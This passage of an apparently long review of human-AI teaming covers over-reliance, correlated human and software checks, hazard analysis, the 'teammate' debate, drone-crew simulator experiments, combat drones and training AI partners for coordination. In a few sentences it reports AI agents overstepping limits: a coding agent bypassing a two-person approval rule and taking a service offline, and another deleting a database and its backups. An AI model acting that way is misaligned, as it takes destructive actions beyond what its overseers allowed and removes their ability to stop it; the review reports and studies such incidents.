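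*Over-reliance* means depending on a machine more than its abilities justify. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last, 41-minute trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the highway. His earlier trips had given him evidence that the system usually worked, but little information about how it handled rare situations like this one. Ahmed and colleagues note that people also reject accurate systems after seeing a single mistake, so warning people to trust machines less isn't a complete answer.

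### What a second check is worth

The person and the machine can guard against such lapses by checking each other. Suppose, for example, that a fleet of robotaxis sends an operator 1,000 requests for help. Of these, 100 involve a real hazard, and the operator wrongly clears 2% of those. If the cars always obey without checking the decision, they make 2 unsafe moves.

Suppose that a car moves only if its software also detects no hazard, and that the software misses 10% of hazards. If its errors are independent of the operator's, it will miss 10% of the 2 hazards the operator missed. That leaves 0.2 unsafe moves, or one in every 5,000 requests. But if the software misses half of the hazards the operator missed, 1 unsafe move remains.

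The software's overall miss rate can be the same in both cases:

| Real hazards | Missed by the software, independent errors | Missed by the software, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98 that the operator recognises | 9.8 | 9 |
| 2 that the operator wrongly clears | 0.2 | 1 |
| All 100 | 10 | 10 |

A test of the software alone would find a 10% miss rate either way, although shared errors lead to five times as many unsafe moves. The link between the errors doesn't have to be strong. In this example, their correlation is only about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In general,

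unsafe moves = hazards × P(operator misses) × P(software misses | operator misses)

The last term is the probability that the software misses a hazard that the operator has already missed. To measure it, a company has to test the operator and the software on the same cases.

The operator and the software will probably share some errors because they rely on the same cameras. Low sun or a parked lorry can hide a hazard from both. The car also sends help requests when a scene is confusing, so its software probably does worse on these scenes than in ordinary driving. In the school-bus case, the remote agent answered wrongly and the software did not stop the car.

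Joint action can also fail when two checks become one. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent, Kiro, that inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. Those rights let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The software's check may also make the operator less careful. If the operator starts to miss 5% of hazards instead of 2%, and the software still misses half of those, 100 hazards will lead to 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 unsafe moves, compared with 2 if there were no second check.

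Checking also causes delay. If the operator correctly clears all 900 harmless requests but the software wrongly refuses to move in 5% of them, there are 45 needless stops. With independent errors, the check prevents 1.8 unsafe moves, or one for every 25 needless stops. With shared errors, it prevents only one for all 45. This may be acceptable if the car is waiting at the kerb, but not if it is standing in a motorway lane. Human checks add work too. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

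### Looking for hazards between the parts

The arithmetic covers missed hazards, but a joint system can also fail when neither partner has missed one. For example, two steering commands that are each safe alone can together cause a crash. Engineers who examine each part separately can overlook such failures. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose analysing the exchanges between person and machine during design.

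The method has five steps. Analysts first draw the task as a diagram with separate lanes for the person and the machine. Each lane contains a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds. The analysts then mark every arrow that crosses between the lanes, check each one against a general list of failures, and rewrite the relevant failures to fit the system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

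Some items on the general list concern the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, or may misuse, abuse or ignore it. The rest concern the machine: how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it gives the same answer to the same input, and whether a small change in the input can flip the output. Analysts also ask how it reports uncertainty and how it performs near the limits of what it was designed for.

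Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented air-traffic system. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, an AI recommends a new landing order, and the controller can accept it or use their own plan. One of the crossing arrows represents the controller reading the recommendation. If even an excellent recommendation takes too long to understand, the AI is no help, and testing the AI's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

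The failure may have either of two opposite effects. The controller may begin to ignore the AI, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. Possible causes include unusual data and software that reshuffles the order after every small change. The designers could deal with the reshuffling by making the software wait for a larger change before revising the order.

Larwood and colleagues want a machine's performance to decline gracefully near its limits. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a supervisor may not notice a gradual decline. The two aims can be compatible. In the icing example, the autopilot could keep the aircraft level while showing the crew how much correction it was applying.

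Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures and did not test whether analysts find more hazards with their method. The method also produces no probabilities, so designers would need other data to decide which hazards matter most.

Two taxonomies from 2026 suggest further failures to look for. Wang and colleagues built theirs from incidents in two public databases, grouping 12 types of failure by whether they happened while the agent was working, after something had gone wrong, or over long use. The most common type, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous agents. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

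All 12 types of failure appeared at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure without ruling it out, and they add that people who must approve a system's actions can come to do so without checking them. Most of their examples involve chatbots or software agents. Their counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they can't be used to work out how often each failure occurs, and less autonomy may still mean fewer failures or less harm.

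Ahmed and colleagues built their taxonomy from published research in fields ranging from journalism to defence. They describe six groups of risks: misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals and anxiety about AI. They argue that one risk can lead to another. For example, a detailed explanation meant to help people check an AI's answer may overload them, so they accept it without checking. If this becomes a habit, they may lose the skill to judge the answers. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that these causal links remain largely untested.

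The two taxonomies would classify the Tesla crash differently. Wang and colleagues list it as a case of dependency that developed over time. In Ahmed and colleagues' scheme, it would count as misplaced trust and probably also as loss of skill, a group that includes out-of-the-loop supervisors. The incident-based scheme is more useful for finding the point at which a person lacked a way to see, stop or undo something. The research-based scheme explains more about why a supervisor stops supervising, but the evidence for its explanation is weaker.

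### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some critics think the word "teammate" encourages people to expect too much of machines. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, says that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman doubts designers can deliver a perfect teammate and fears users will feel misled. He prefers terms such as "supertool", "tele-bot" and "active appliance", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

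SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports similar concerns from Lionel Robert, a professor of information at the University of Michigan. He warns that people who treat human-like robots as peers may become attached to them and misuse them, expect them to take responsibility, or misjudge what they are suitable for. The article also quotes the objection that the word leads designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently. The simulated drone pilot's deliberate forgetfulness is an extreme case of such imitation. It suits training but would be of little use to a working crew.

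The National Academies committee accepted that the objections had merit but kept the word. It defines a team by its members' interdependence, not by their equality. A soldier relies on a helmet or a map, but neither has a role that depends on the soldier's. A search dog does have such a role, and nobody expects it to search as a human would. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for human-factors specialists, also compares machines to animals and argues that calling a machine a teammate doesn't put it in control or make it human-like. The committee also thought the word was useful because it directs designers towards abilities such as mutual support and back-up, which AI systems at the time largely lacked.

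The animal comparison is a good reply to the claim that only people can be teammates, but a weaker one to Shneiderman's worry about users, who may not know the committee's definition and may expect a "teammate" to speak up when it is in trouble. The two sides also disagree less than the argument suggests. Like Shneiderman, the committee wants a human in charge, and it lists a 2005 article by Klein, Feltovich and Woods, three of the researchers behind the ten challenges, among the works that share his concerns. Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose replacing "teammate" with "sidekick". Researchers could test the effect of the word by giving two groups the same system under different names and comparing how often each group checks the system's work.

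## Experiments: an AI pilot in a three-person drone crew

Nancy Cooke, a cognitive scientist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues have run experiments close to that test. In the first, they gave every crew in a drone simulator a human pilot but told half of the crews that the pilot was a computer. In the second, a working AI pilot replaced the human. In the third, the crews had to cope with faulty screens and a faulty pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the first two experiments in detail.

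### The task and its scores

The crew has to photograph ground targets. A routine 40-minute mission has 11 or 12 targets, and a hard one has 20. The targets lie in restricted zones that the aircraft must enter and leave at set waypoints.

Because the navigator, photographer and pilot each hold part of what a picture needs, every target requires three exchanges in order. The navigator sends the pilot information about the next waypoint. The pilot and the photographer then negotiate an altitude and airspeed. Finally, the photographer gives the other two feedback on whether the picture is good. Cooke and colleagues measure the timing of these exchanges with a ratio:

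κ = (time from information to feedback) / (time from negotiation to feedback)

If the information arrives at minute 0, the crew negotiates at minute 2 and the feedback comes at minute 3, κ is 3/1 = 3. If the crew negotiates at minute 0, the information arrives at minute 2 and the feedback still comes at minute 3, κ is 1/3. A value below 1 means the crew negotiated before the pilot had the information.

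The crews communicate only by text chat. Earlier crews had used an intercom, but the AI pilot could handle text better than speech, and military command posts were also moving to text. To see how the change affected crews, Cooke and colleagues compared ten all-human crews that used text with ten that used the intercom. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message. The intercom crews scored higher in every mission, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

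A crew starts each mission with 1,000 points. It loses points for time spent in a warning or alarm state, for missed targets and, most heavily, for taking good photographs too slowly. A separate score, target processing efficiency, subtracts one point for every second the aircraft spends around a target and 200 for a bad or missed picture. A crew that needs 60 seconds scores 940 with a good picture and 740 without one. Observers also rate the crew's teamwork at each target from 1 to 5 and note whether it copes with surprises, such as a new target mid-mission.

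### How the AI pilot read and acted

ACT-R, the framework behind the AI pilot, stores facts in a memory and skills as if-then rules. Each fact has a level of activation that affects how easily the program can recall it. At each step the program picks a rule whose conditions match the current situation and carries out its action, such as recalling a fact, looking at another part of the screen or clicking the mouse. The AI pilot had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest models of human thinking built at the time.

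The program read each message one word at a time and adjusted its interpretation as it went, without looking ahead or going back. It used the result to update its picture of the mission, including the aircraft's position, the next waypoint and the limits that applied there. As Myers explains, the program also classified each message by its purpose. A teammate's question created an obligation to answer, and the program's own question created an expectation of a reply. The program could then use its question to interpret a short answer, such as a bare number. A timer kept it from repeating the same request too often. To write a message, it chose a ready-made sentence and filled in one or two blanks.

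The AI pilot's partners still had to write carefully. Cooke and colleagues gave them model sentences and told them to put everything about a waypoint into one message. If the navigator split the description across two messages, the photographer's request about the current target might arrive in between, and the pilot might apply it to the next target. They also told the partners to avoid abbreviations and spelling mistakes. The program was unlikely to recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area, partly because the misspelling resembles the common word "here".

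In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two seats, the AI pilot averaged 889 points, compared with 767 for human pilots in the later experiment.

### A human pilot whom crews took for an AI

In the *Wizard of Oz method*, a hidden person plays the part of a machine so that researchers can study how people treat the machine before it works. Demir, McNeese and Cooke used a simple version in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*. They told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a synthetic agent, and in ten other crews that the pilot was a person at another site. All the pilots were ordinary participants. The crews completed five missions.

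Believing that the pilot was an AI made almost no difference to the team score, which averaged 256 in crews with a supposed AI and 259 in the others. But people who had heard that the pilot was an AI rated it more highly as a team member, were keener to fly with it again and reported less workload by the last mission.

Crews with a supposed AI also exchanged 696 suggestions, mostly from the navigator and photographer, compared with 511 in the other crews. Cooke and colleagues think people felt a greater need to control a machine, but the difference in the average number of suggestions was not statistically significant. Cooke and Myers (2013) had reported, as a first impression in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, that people ignored the supposed AI and wrote to it tersely. But in the full data, crews with a supposed AI sent about 109 messages per mission, compared with 102 in the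 others, though the count did not measure message length.

It is also unclear how many people believed the cover story. At the end, 90% of the navigators and photographers who had been told their pilot was an AI said they had at some point suspected it was a human. The question was leading, so the true share may be lower.

The researchers also studied the rhythm of communication using a measure called *determinism*. They divided a mission into one-minute slices and recorded which of the three crew members sent a message in each. They then looked for minutes with the same pattern and checked whether the minutes that followed also matched. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to a repeated sequence of minutes.

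Suppose A, B and C stand for three patterns, such as "only the navigator writes" or "nobody writes". In the six minutes ABCABC, each pattern occurs twice and the sequence ABC repeats, so determinism is 100%. In ABCBAC, each pattern also occurs twice, but no two neighbouring minutes repeat in the same order, so determinism is 0%. The higher the determinism, the easier it is to predict from the last few minutes who will write next.

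Across all 20 crews, Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference in determinism between those with a supposed AI pilot and those with an acknowledged human pilot (p = 0.23). Two high-performing crews, one of each kind, did differ widely, with determinism of 77.6% for the crew with the supposed AI pilot and 46% for the crew with the acknowledged human pilot.

### A working AI pilot

In the second experiment, the ACT-R program was the pilot in ten crews. Ten other crews had an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten had a trained experimenter, who followed a script to prompt each teammate for the right information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions, the last of which was hard. The table gives the average results.

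| Measure | AI pilot | Ordinary participant | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates to teammates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that crews with the AI performed as well at the mission level as ordinary human crews but processed targets less efficiently. Ten crews of each kind are too few to show that mission performance was equal. The AI crews' team score was 44 points higher (p = 0.178), a result compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 20 points in the human crews' favour to about 110 in the AI crews' favour.

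The AI pilot's own score fell from 889 with software partners to 608 with people, well below the human novices' score. This was partly because the AI stopped interacting with its teammates in four of its 50 missions, even though they were writing to it correctly. The researchers had to estimate the missing team scores statistically. Between the first and fourth missions, which were equally difficult, the novices' scores rose while the AI's fell. The earlier test with simple software partners had not revealed either problem.

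The trained experimenter's crews did best on every performance measure, and their odds of overcoming a surprise were more than four times those of ordinary crews. Their navigators and photographers were as new to the task as those in other crews, so one teammate who managed the flow of information well was enough to improve the whole crew's performance. These crews are therefore a better guide to what an AI pilot might achieve than to how people normally perform.

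### Asking without offering

Researchers distinguish between *pulling* information (asking for it) and *pushing* it (sending it before anyone asks). For example, a pilot pushes information by telling the photographer, without being asked, that the aircraft has reached 2,500 feet, while a photographer who has to ask for the altitude is pulling it.

The AI pilot asked for the information it needed, but it had little knowledge of its teammates' tasks, so it rarely gave them the information they needed in time. Its human teammates came to do the same. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, notes that they seemed to reciprocate the AI's failure to anticipate. He compares this with an experiment by Chiou and Lee in which people managing a simulated hospital schedule shared fewer resources with a computer agent that shared less with them.

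This could easily happen in the simulator. If the pilot always asks for the next waypoint, the navigator has little reason to send it early. If the pilot never volunteers the altitude, the photographer must ask for it or wait. The crew then handles each target as a series of questions and answers, which works until something happens that nobody thinks to ask about. Klein and colleagues require that partners be able to predict one another. Here the people learn when the AI will ask, but the AI doesn't learn what they will need.

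The message counts support this account, but less clearly than the summary suggests. Crews with the AI sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often, but they didn't ask more questions overall. In the first mission they asked about one another's status 5.5 times on average, compared with 14.2 times in ordinary crews. By the fifth mission the number in ordinary crews had fallen to 7.4, as people learned to share information without being asked, while in crews with the AI it stayed at about 5.8.

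The instructions may explain some of this. People who put everything about a waypoint into one carefully worded message have less need to send updates, whether the pilot is a human or an AI. An experiment could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the AI pilot by giving an all-human crew the same writing rules.

The researchers describe coordination as rigid in crews with the AI and too erratic to build up a routine in ordinary crews. The experimenter's crews fell in between. They had a routine but could depart from it, which the researchers call *metastable*. In three crews that illustrate the pattern, determinism was 52% with the AI, 47% with the experimenter and 34% with an ordinary participant.

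These values aren't a general standard for good teamwork. The belief experiment used 46% to illustrate an ordinary crew, almost the same as the 47% that illustrated the ideal here. Determinism also doesn't reflect what the messages are about, and a long silence counts as a repeated pattern. In the example with the AI pilot, much of the predictability came from minutes when nobody wrote anything. The crew might have had a smooth routine, or its members might have stopped helping one another.

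### Ten missions with failures

The third experiment tested how crews respond when the equipment or the pilot goes wrong. Lematta describes 22 crews, each with two participants and a trained researcher who imitated the AI pilot from another room. Using a person let the researchers produce the same faults at the same targets for every crew. The crews flew four missions in the first session and six in a second session one or two weeks later.

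The researchers introduced three kinds of trouble:

- In automation failures, part of a display stopped giving correct information. The pilot might lose the current airspeed and altitude, for example, and a teammate who could still see them had to pass them on.
- In autonomy failures, the pilot itself behaved wrongly. It misunderstood all or part of a waypoint message, or flew on before the photographer had finished. The crew had to keep repeating the information or order the pilot back.
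- In the cyber-attack, during the last 20 minutes of the tenth mission, the pilot began to fly towards enemy territory. The crew could stop it by contacting an intelligence officer, played by another experimenter.

With practice, crews overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they handled the cyber-attack badly. Automation failures were probably easier to diagnose. Someone who noticed a blank display could fix the problem by sending the missing number. When the AI pilot flew to the wrong place, it might have misread a message, moved on because the photographer was slow (as a human might) or come under attack, and it never confirmed how it had interpreted messages.

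Two crews reacted very differently to the failures in the final mission. In one, all three members sent more messages during each failure, and the crew overcame all of them, including the attack. In the other, the crew dealt with the faulty display, but the navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure and the photographer may never have noticed the attack.

To test whether better crews experimented more, Lematta counted messages that were new for a crew in their content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine messages about targets. He excluded three crews because of missing data or very low scores and sorted the other 19 by performance. The five best crews sent about 46 new messages per mission, the seven in the middle 22 and the seven weakest 36. Only the difference between the best and middle groups was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard. The weakest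 crews also tried new things, so what crews said or when they said it may have mattered more than whether it was new.

The experiment also complicates the finding about rigid crews. Over ten missions, people offered more information without being asked and requested less, although the pilot was imitating the AI. Crews can therefore learn to anticipate what teammates need to know even when the pilot doesn't. However, the experiment had no all-human crews for comparison, and a person imitating the AI may be easier to work with than the AI itself.

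### What trainees might learn from an AI partner

The Air Force researchers built the AI pilot to replace a missing crew member in training. Myers concludes that it did so without harming the training, because its human partners scored about as well as people who flew with a human novice. The photographers' averages were nearly identical, at 952 and 953. Navigators lost an average of 250 points with the AI and 236 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although those with the AI tended to lose more points for missing important waypoints.

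These scores come from missions flown with the AI. The trainees didn't fly with a human pilot afterwards, which is what the training is for. Myers and his co-authors had worried that a flawless partner would teach people to expect perfection. The results point to a less obvious risk, that people learn to be passive from a passive partner. A navigator trained with this AI might learn to wait for the pilot's question, to write in set sentences and to do without confirmation that the pilot has understood. In a human crew, waiting to be asked would slow everyone down, and doing without confirmation could be dangerous.

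To test directly whether habits learned with the AI carry over to human crews, researchers could train some people with the AI and others with a human pilot, then put them all in human crews and compare how they share information. If the habits do carry over, the results from the trained experimenter suggest a remedy. Cooke and colleagues propose an AI that pushes and pulls information as the experimenter did, so that its partners learn good coordination by taking part in it. Trainees might come to depend on this AI's prompts, which is another reason to test them without it.

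The economic case was weak too. The AI pilot took more than a decade and millions of dollars to develop. Myers calculates that even if replacing one of the three crew members cut training costs by a third, recovering the investment would probably take another decade. Most of the AI pilot's flying and dialogue skills were also specific to this simulator.

The experimental setup limits how far the findings apply to other teams. The participants were mostly students who had never met, flying a task they had learned that day with a program that had trouble with misspelled words. A teammate built on a language model would handle the misspellings, but it might still not give the photographer the altitude when it's needed. Newer systems are therefore more likely to fail to offer information than to fail to read it.

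### AI-flown aircraft beside human crews

The US Air Force has begun to fly AI-controlled jets with crewed fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. General Atomics first flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* (Taylor) reports a later test in which an operator on the ground switched on the autonomy software and sent the aircraft mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. This is an example of supervisory control.

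In 2026, a second type of semi-autonomous aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, operated alongside crewed aircraft in an exercise in Nevada, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Much of the exercise was ground work, such as refuelling, loading inert missiles and preparing the aircraft to fly again. In September, Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported that the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed fighters too. Aircraft can fly together without sharing a task, and Trevithick described actual teaming trials as still to come.

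In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone from the air. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out, in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, also describes the flight as a demonstration of tactical control from the air. The flight went well beyond the simulator in that a fighter pilot directed a real jet while flying another. But it was a narrower test of teamwork because it involved one pilot and one drone, and ExecutiveGov does not say what the drone reported back.

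Cooke's experiments suggest that the messages a drone sends back deserve as much attention as the orders it receives. A drone that carries out every instruction may still fail to report that it has lost sight of a target or misinterpreted part of an order, and a pilot busy with another aircraft has little time to ask. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready drones of this kind by 2032. Trevithick expects an exercise called Emerald Flag to give it a new opportunity to test how they work with crewed aircraft (*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026). Recording which information the drones send unprompted, and which the pilots have to request, would allow a comparison with the simulator crews.

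## Experiments: AI partners trained in games and language-model teammates

The ACT-R pilot followed rules that its designers wrote by hand. Newer AI partners more often learn by trial and reward. An easy way to give them practice is *self-play*, in which one program controls both players and improves both. Self-play produced programs with superhuman skill at chess, Go and poker. When the players have to cooperate, however, the agent may work badly with a person even if it works smoothly with its copy.

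Researchers study this problem mainly in two games. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before the game ends. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and they score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order.

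### Why practice with a copy is not enough

When an AI expects perfect play, a mistake by the other player helps it in a competitive game and hurts it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a move that earns it 3 points if its opponent plays perfectly and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that earns the pair 8 points if its partner plays perfectly but 1, the worst result available, if the partner blunders.

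Even a partner who makes no mistakes may use a different convention. An agent trained with a copy of itself can settle on any convention that works, and nothing in the training favours one that a person would recognise. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a Hanabi agent that hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint to mean it should play the second card.

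A game with ten levers is a simple version of the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If both pull the same lever, the team receives that lever's payoff. Otherwise the team gets nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and have no labels to distinguish them. The tenth pays 0.9.

A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine levers worth 1.0, because it and its copy can settle on the same one during training. A separately trained agent also learns to pull one of these nine, but not necessarily the same one, so the two agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the one lever worth 0.9. Self-play doesn't find this solution because 0.9 is a lower training score than 1.0.

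Suppose a person pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random. An AI that pulls the odd lever earns 0.9p on average, while one that pulls a 1.0 lever earns (1 − p)/9. The odd lever is better whenever p is above about 0.11, so it is the better choice even if only one person in eight pulls it. But if the levers stood in a numbered row, many people might choose the first one, and an AI that ignored the numbers would miss this.

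*Zero-shot coordination* is the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt. Researchers have tried three main ways to train for it.

### Imitating people

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked together and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a technique called *behaviour cloning*. A second agent then learned to earn points by trial and reward, first playing with a copy of itself (self-play) and gradually switching to the human model as its partner.

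The human model was crude. It sometimes got stuck, such as when two copies kept walking into each other, so the researchers made it take a random action whenever it stayed in one place for three time steps. Unlike a real person, it also never learned from its partner.

To test the agents, the researchers trained a second human model on the half of the recordings they had set aside. Agents that had practised only with AI partners did far worse with this simulated person than with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the first human model did much better. An agent that planned its moves in advance did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it planned for one human model and played with the other. Planning in detail around a wrong prediction can therefore work worse than responding more flexibly.

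### Practising with varied partners

*Fictitious co-play* needs no recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differed only in the random numbers used to set up their neural networks, but this was enough to produce different conventions. The researchers saved each agent before training, at half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert.

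They then trained a new agent with partners from this pool. The partners could no longer learn, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Training the partners separately also matters, because members of a population that learns together tend to settle on the same conventions, and an agent that practises with them meets little variety.

The less skilled partners were essential. When the new agent worked with a model of a human player, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game, compared with 4.7 when the training pool left out the earlier versions. With a partner that acted at random, removing the earlier versions cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks brought no further gain.

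This method would not solve the lever game. Fully trained partners from the pool would each pull one of the 1.0 levers rather than the odd one, so the new agent would also learn to pull a 1.0 lever. The game has only one move, so the agent could not see its partner's choice and adjust. In Overcooked, an agent can watch which way the other cook walks and go the same way round. Varied practice is therefore most useful when the partners have time to observe each other.

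### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues' *other-play* takes a different approach, training an agent to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. Ordinary self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that give the two players the highest expected score:

maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play instead maximises the average score over all the ways of relabelling the game that leave it essentially unchanged:

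maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

In the lever game, φ shuffles the names of the nine 1.0 levers. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner pulls lever 3 only one time in nine after the shuffle. The shuffle never affects the odd lever, because its payoff is different. The average payoff is 0.11 for any of the nine and 0.9 for the odd one, so the agent learns to pull the odd one.

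In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. During training, each agent sees its own random shuffle of them, so agents can't rely on a private code such as "red means play your newest card". They can still use a code that treats all colours alike. In one trained pair, an agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Other-play can also leave more than one solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which each player sees the other's first choice before making a second. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. The two plans are equally good and stay the same however the levers are relabelled, but a player who repeats will fail with one who switches. The method also depends on the designer knowing which parts of the task are interchangeable, which is easy for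 the colours of playing cards but much harder for a kitchen or a road.

### How the trained partners did with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, and each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Overall, it did better than agents that had practised only with AI partners, and the difference was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than with each other.

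Its advantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated person, probably because people learned the other agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, a self-play agent usually expected traffic to flow in one direction and kept colliding with the human cook until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited for its partner to deliver the soup, while the human was filling the bottom one. A pair's score therefore partly measures how well the person copes with the agent.

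Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the human model helped only because it exposed the agent to more situations. Strouse and colleagues' results suggest that variety was more important than Carroll and colleagues expected. In the Strouse study, each of 114 participants played with agents from every training method, and after every two games said which of the two partners they preferred. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than those trained with self-play, joint population training or a human model, and participants strongly preferred them as partners.

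Recordings of people may still be useful for training. Strouse and colleagues' human model learned from only five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had used, and more data might have produced a stronger competitor. Fictitious co-play can also fail with people who have their own preferences, because its practice partners all learned only to earn points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested it in kitchens that offered both onions and tomatoes. When a person wanted to make only tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

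Later work looked for conventions more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on a range of conventions, did better than an expert human partner, whose average score with participants was 3.25. The evidence for this result was fairly weak (p = 0.045) and came from one kitchen. People in the study followed several conventions, so an agent that learned only the most common one would still fail with some partners.

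*CooT* (2025) studies an agent that learns to coordinate "in context", meaning from what happens during play, without further training. Its participants played one game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens, whereas Carroll and colleagues' participants stayed with one type of agent throughout. Changing partners often gives people less time to learn an agent's habits, so the agent has to do more of the adapting.

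Hu and colleagues first paired Hanabi agents with others that had learned separately by the same method. Some agents also learned to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, a task called *card prediction*.

| Training | Score with the partner from training | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
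| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so they don't predict the differences in the right column. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to base their moves on facts about the cards instead of private codes.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent, which was also trained to predict cards, and one with a leading self-play agent from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. On the same decks, pairs with the other-play agent scored higher in 15 cases, lower in 3 and the same in 2.

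The self-play agent in this comparison had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting numbers, so success with other AI systems didn't guarantee success with people. The other-play agent also had plenty of room to improve, since a hand-written program designed for human partners had averaged about 15 points in an earlier study. The two averages come from different players, but they are no evidence that learning had made hand-written conventions obsolete.

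### Language models as teammates

Language models are trained on human-written text, so they have already learned many human conventions. They can request a waypoint or hand over a task in words that a person understands. Experiments with them have revealed problems in using and checking the information that teammates exchange.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides office and software work among three roles. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot change any files. The Executor changes the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then decides whether the work passes. Each role has an isolated computing environment, so no agent can do another's job. An automatic grader then checks the result against the requirements.

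The tasks include repairing software, correcting data and working out what caused a system failure. In many of them, a critical rule appears only in the full requirements. If the Planner fails to pass it on, the Executor cannot find it.

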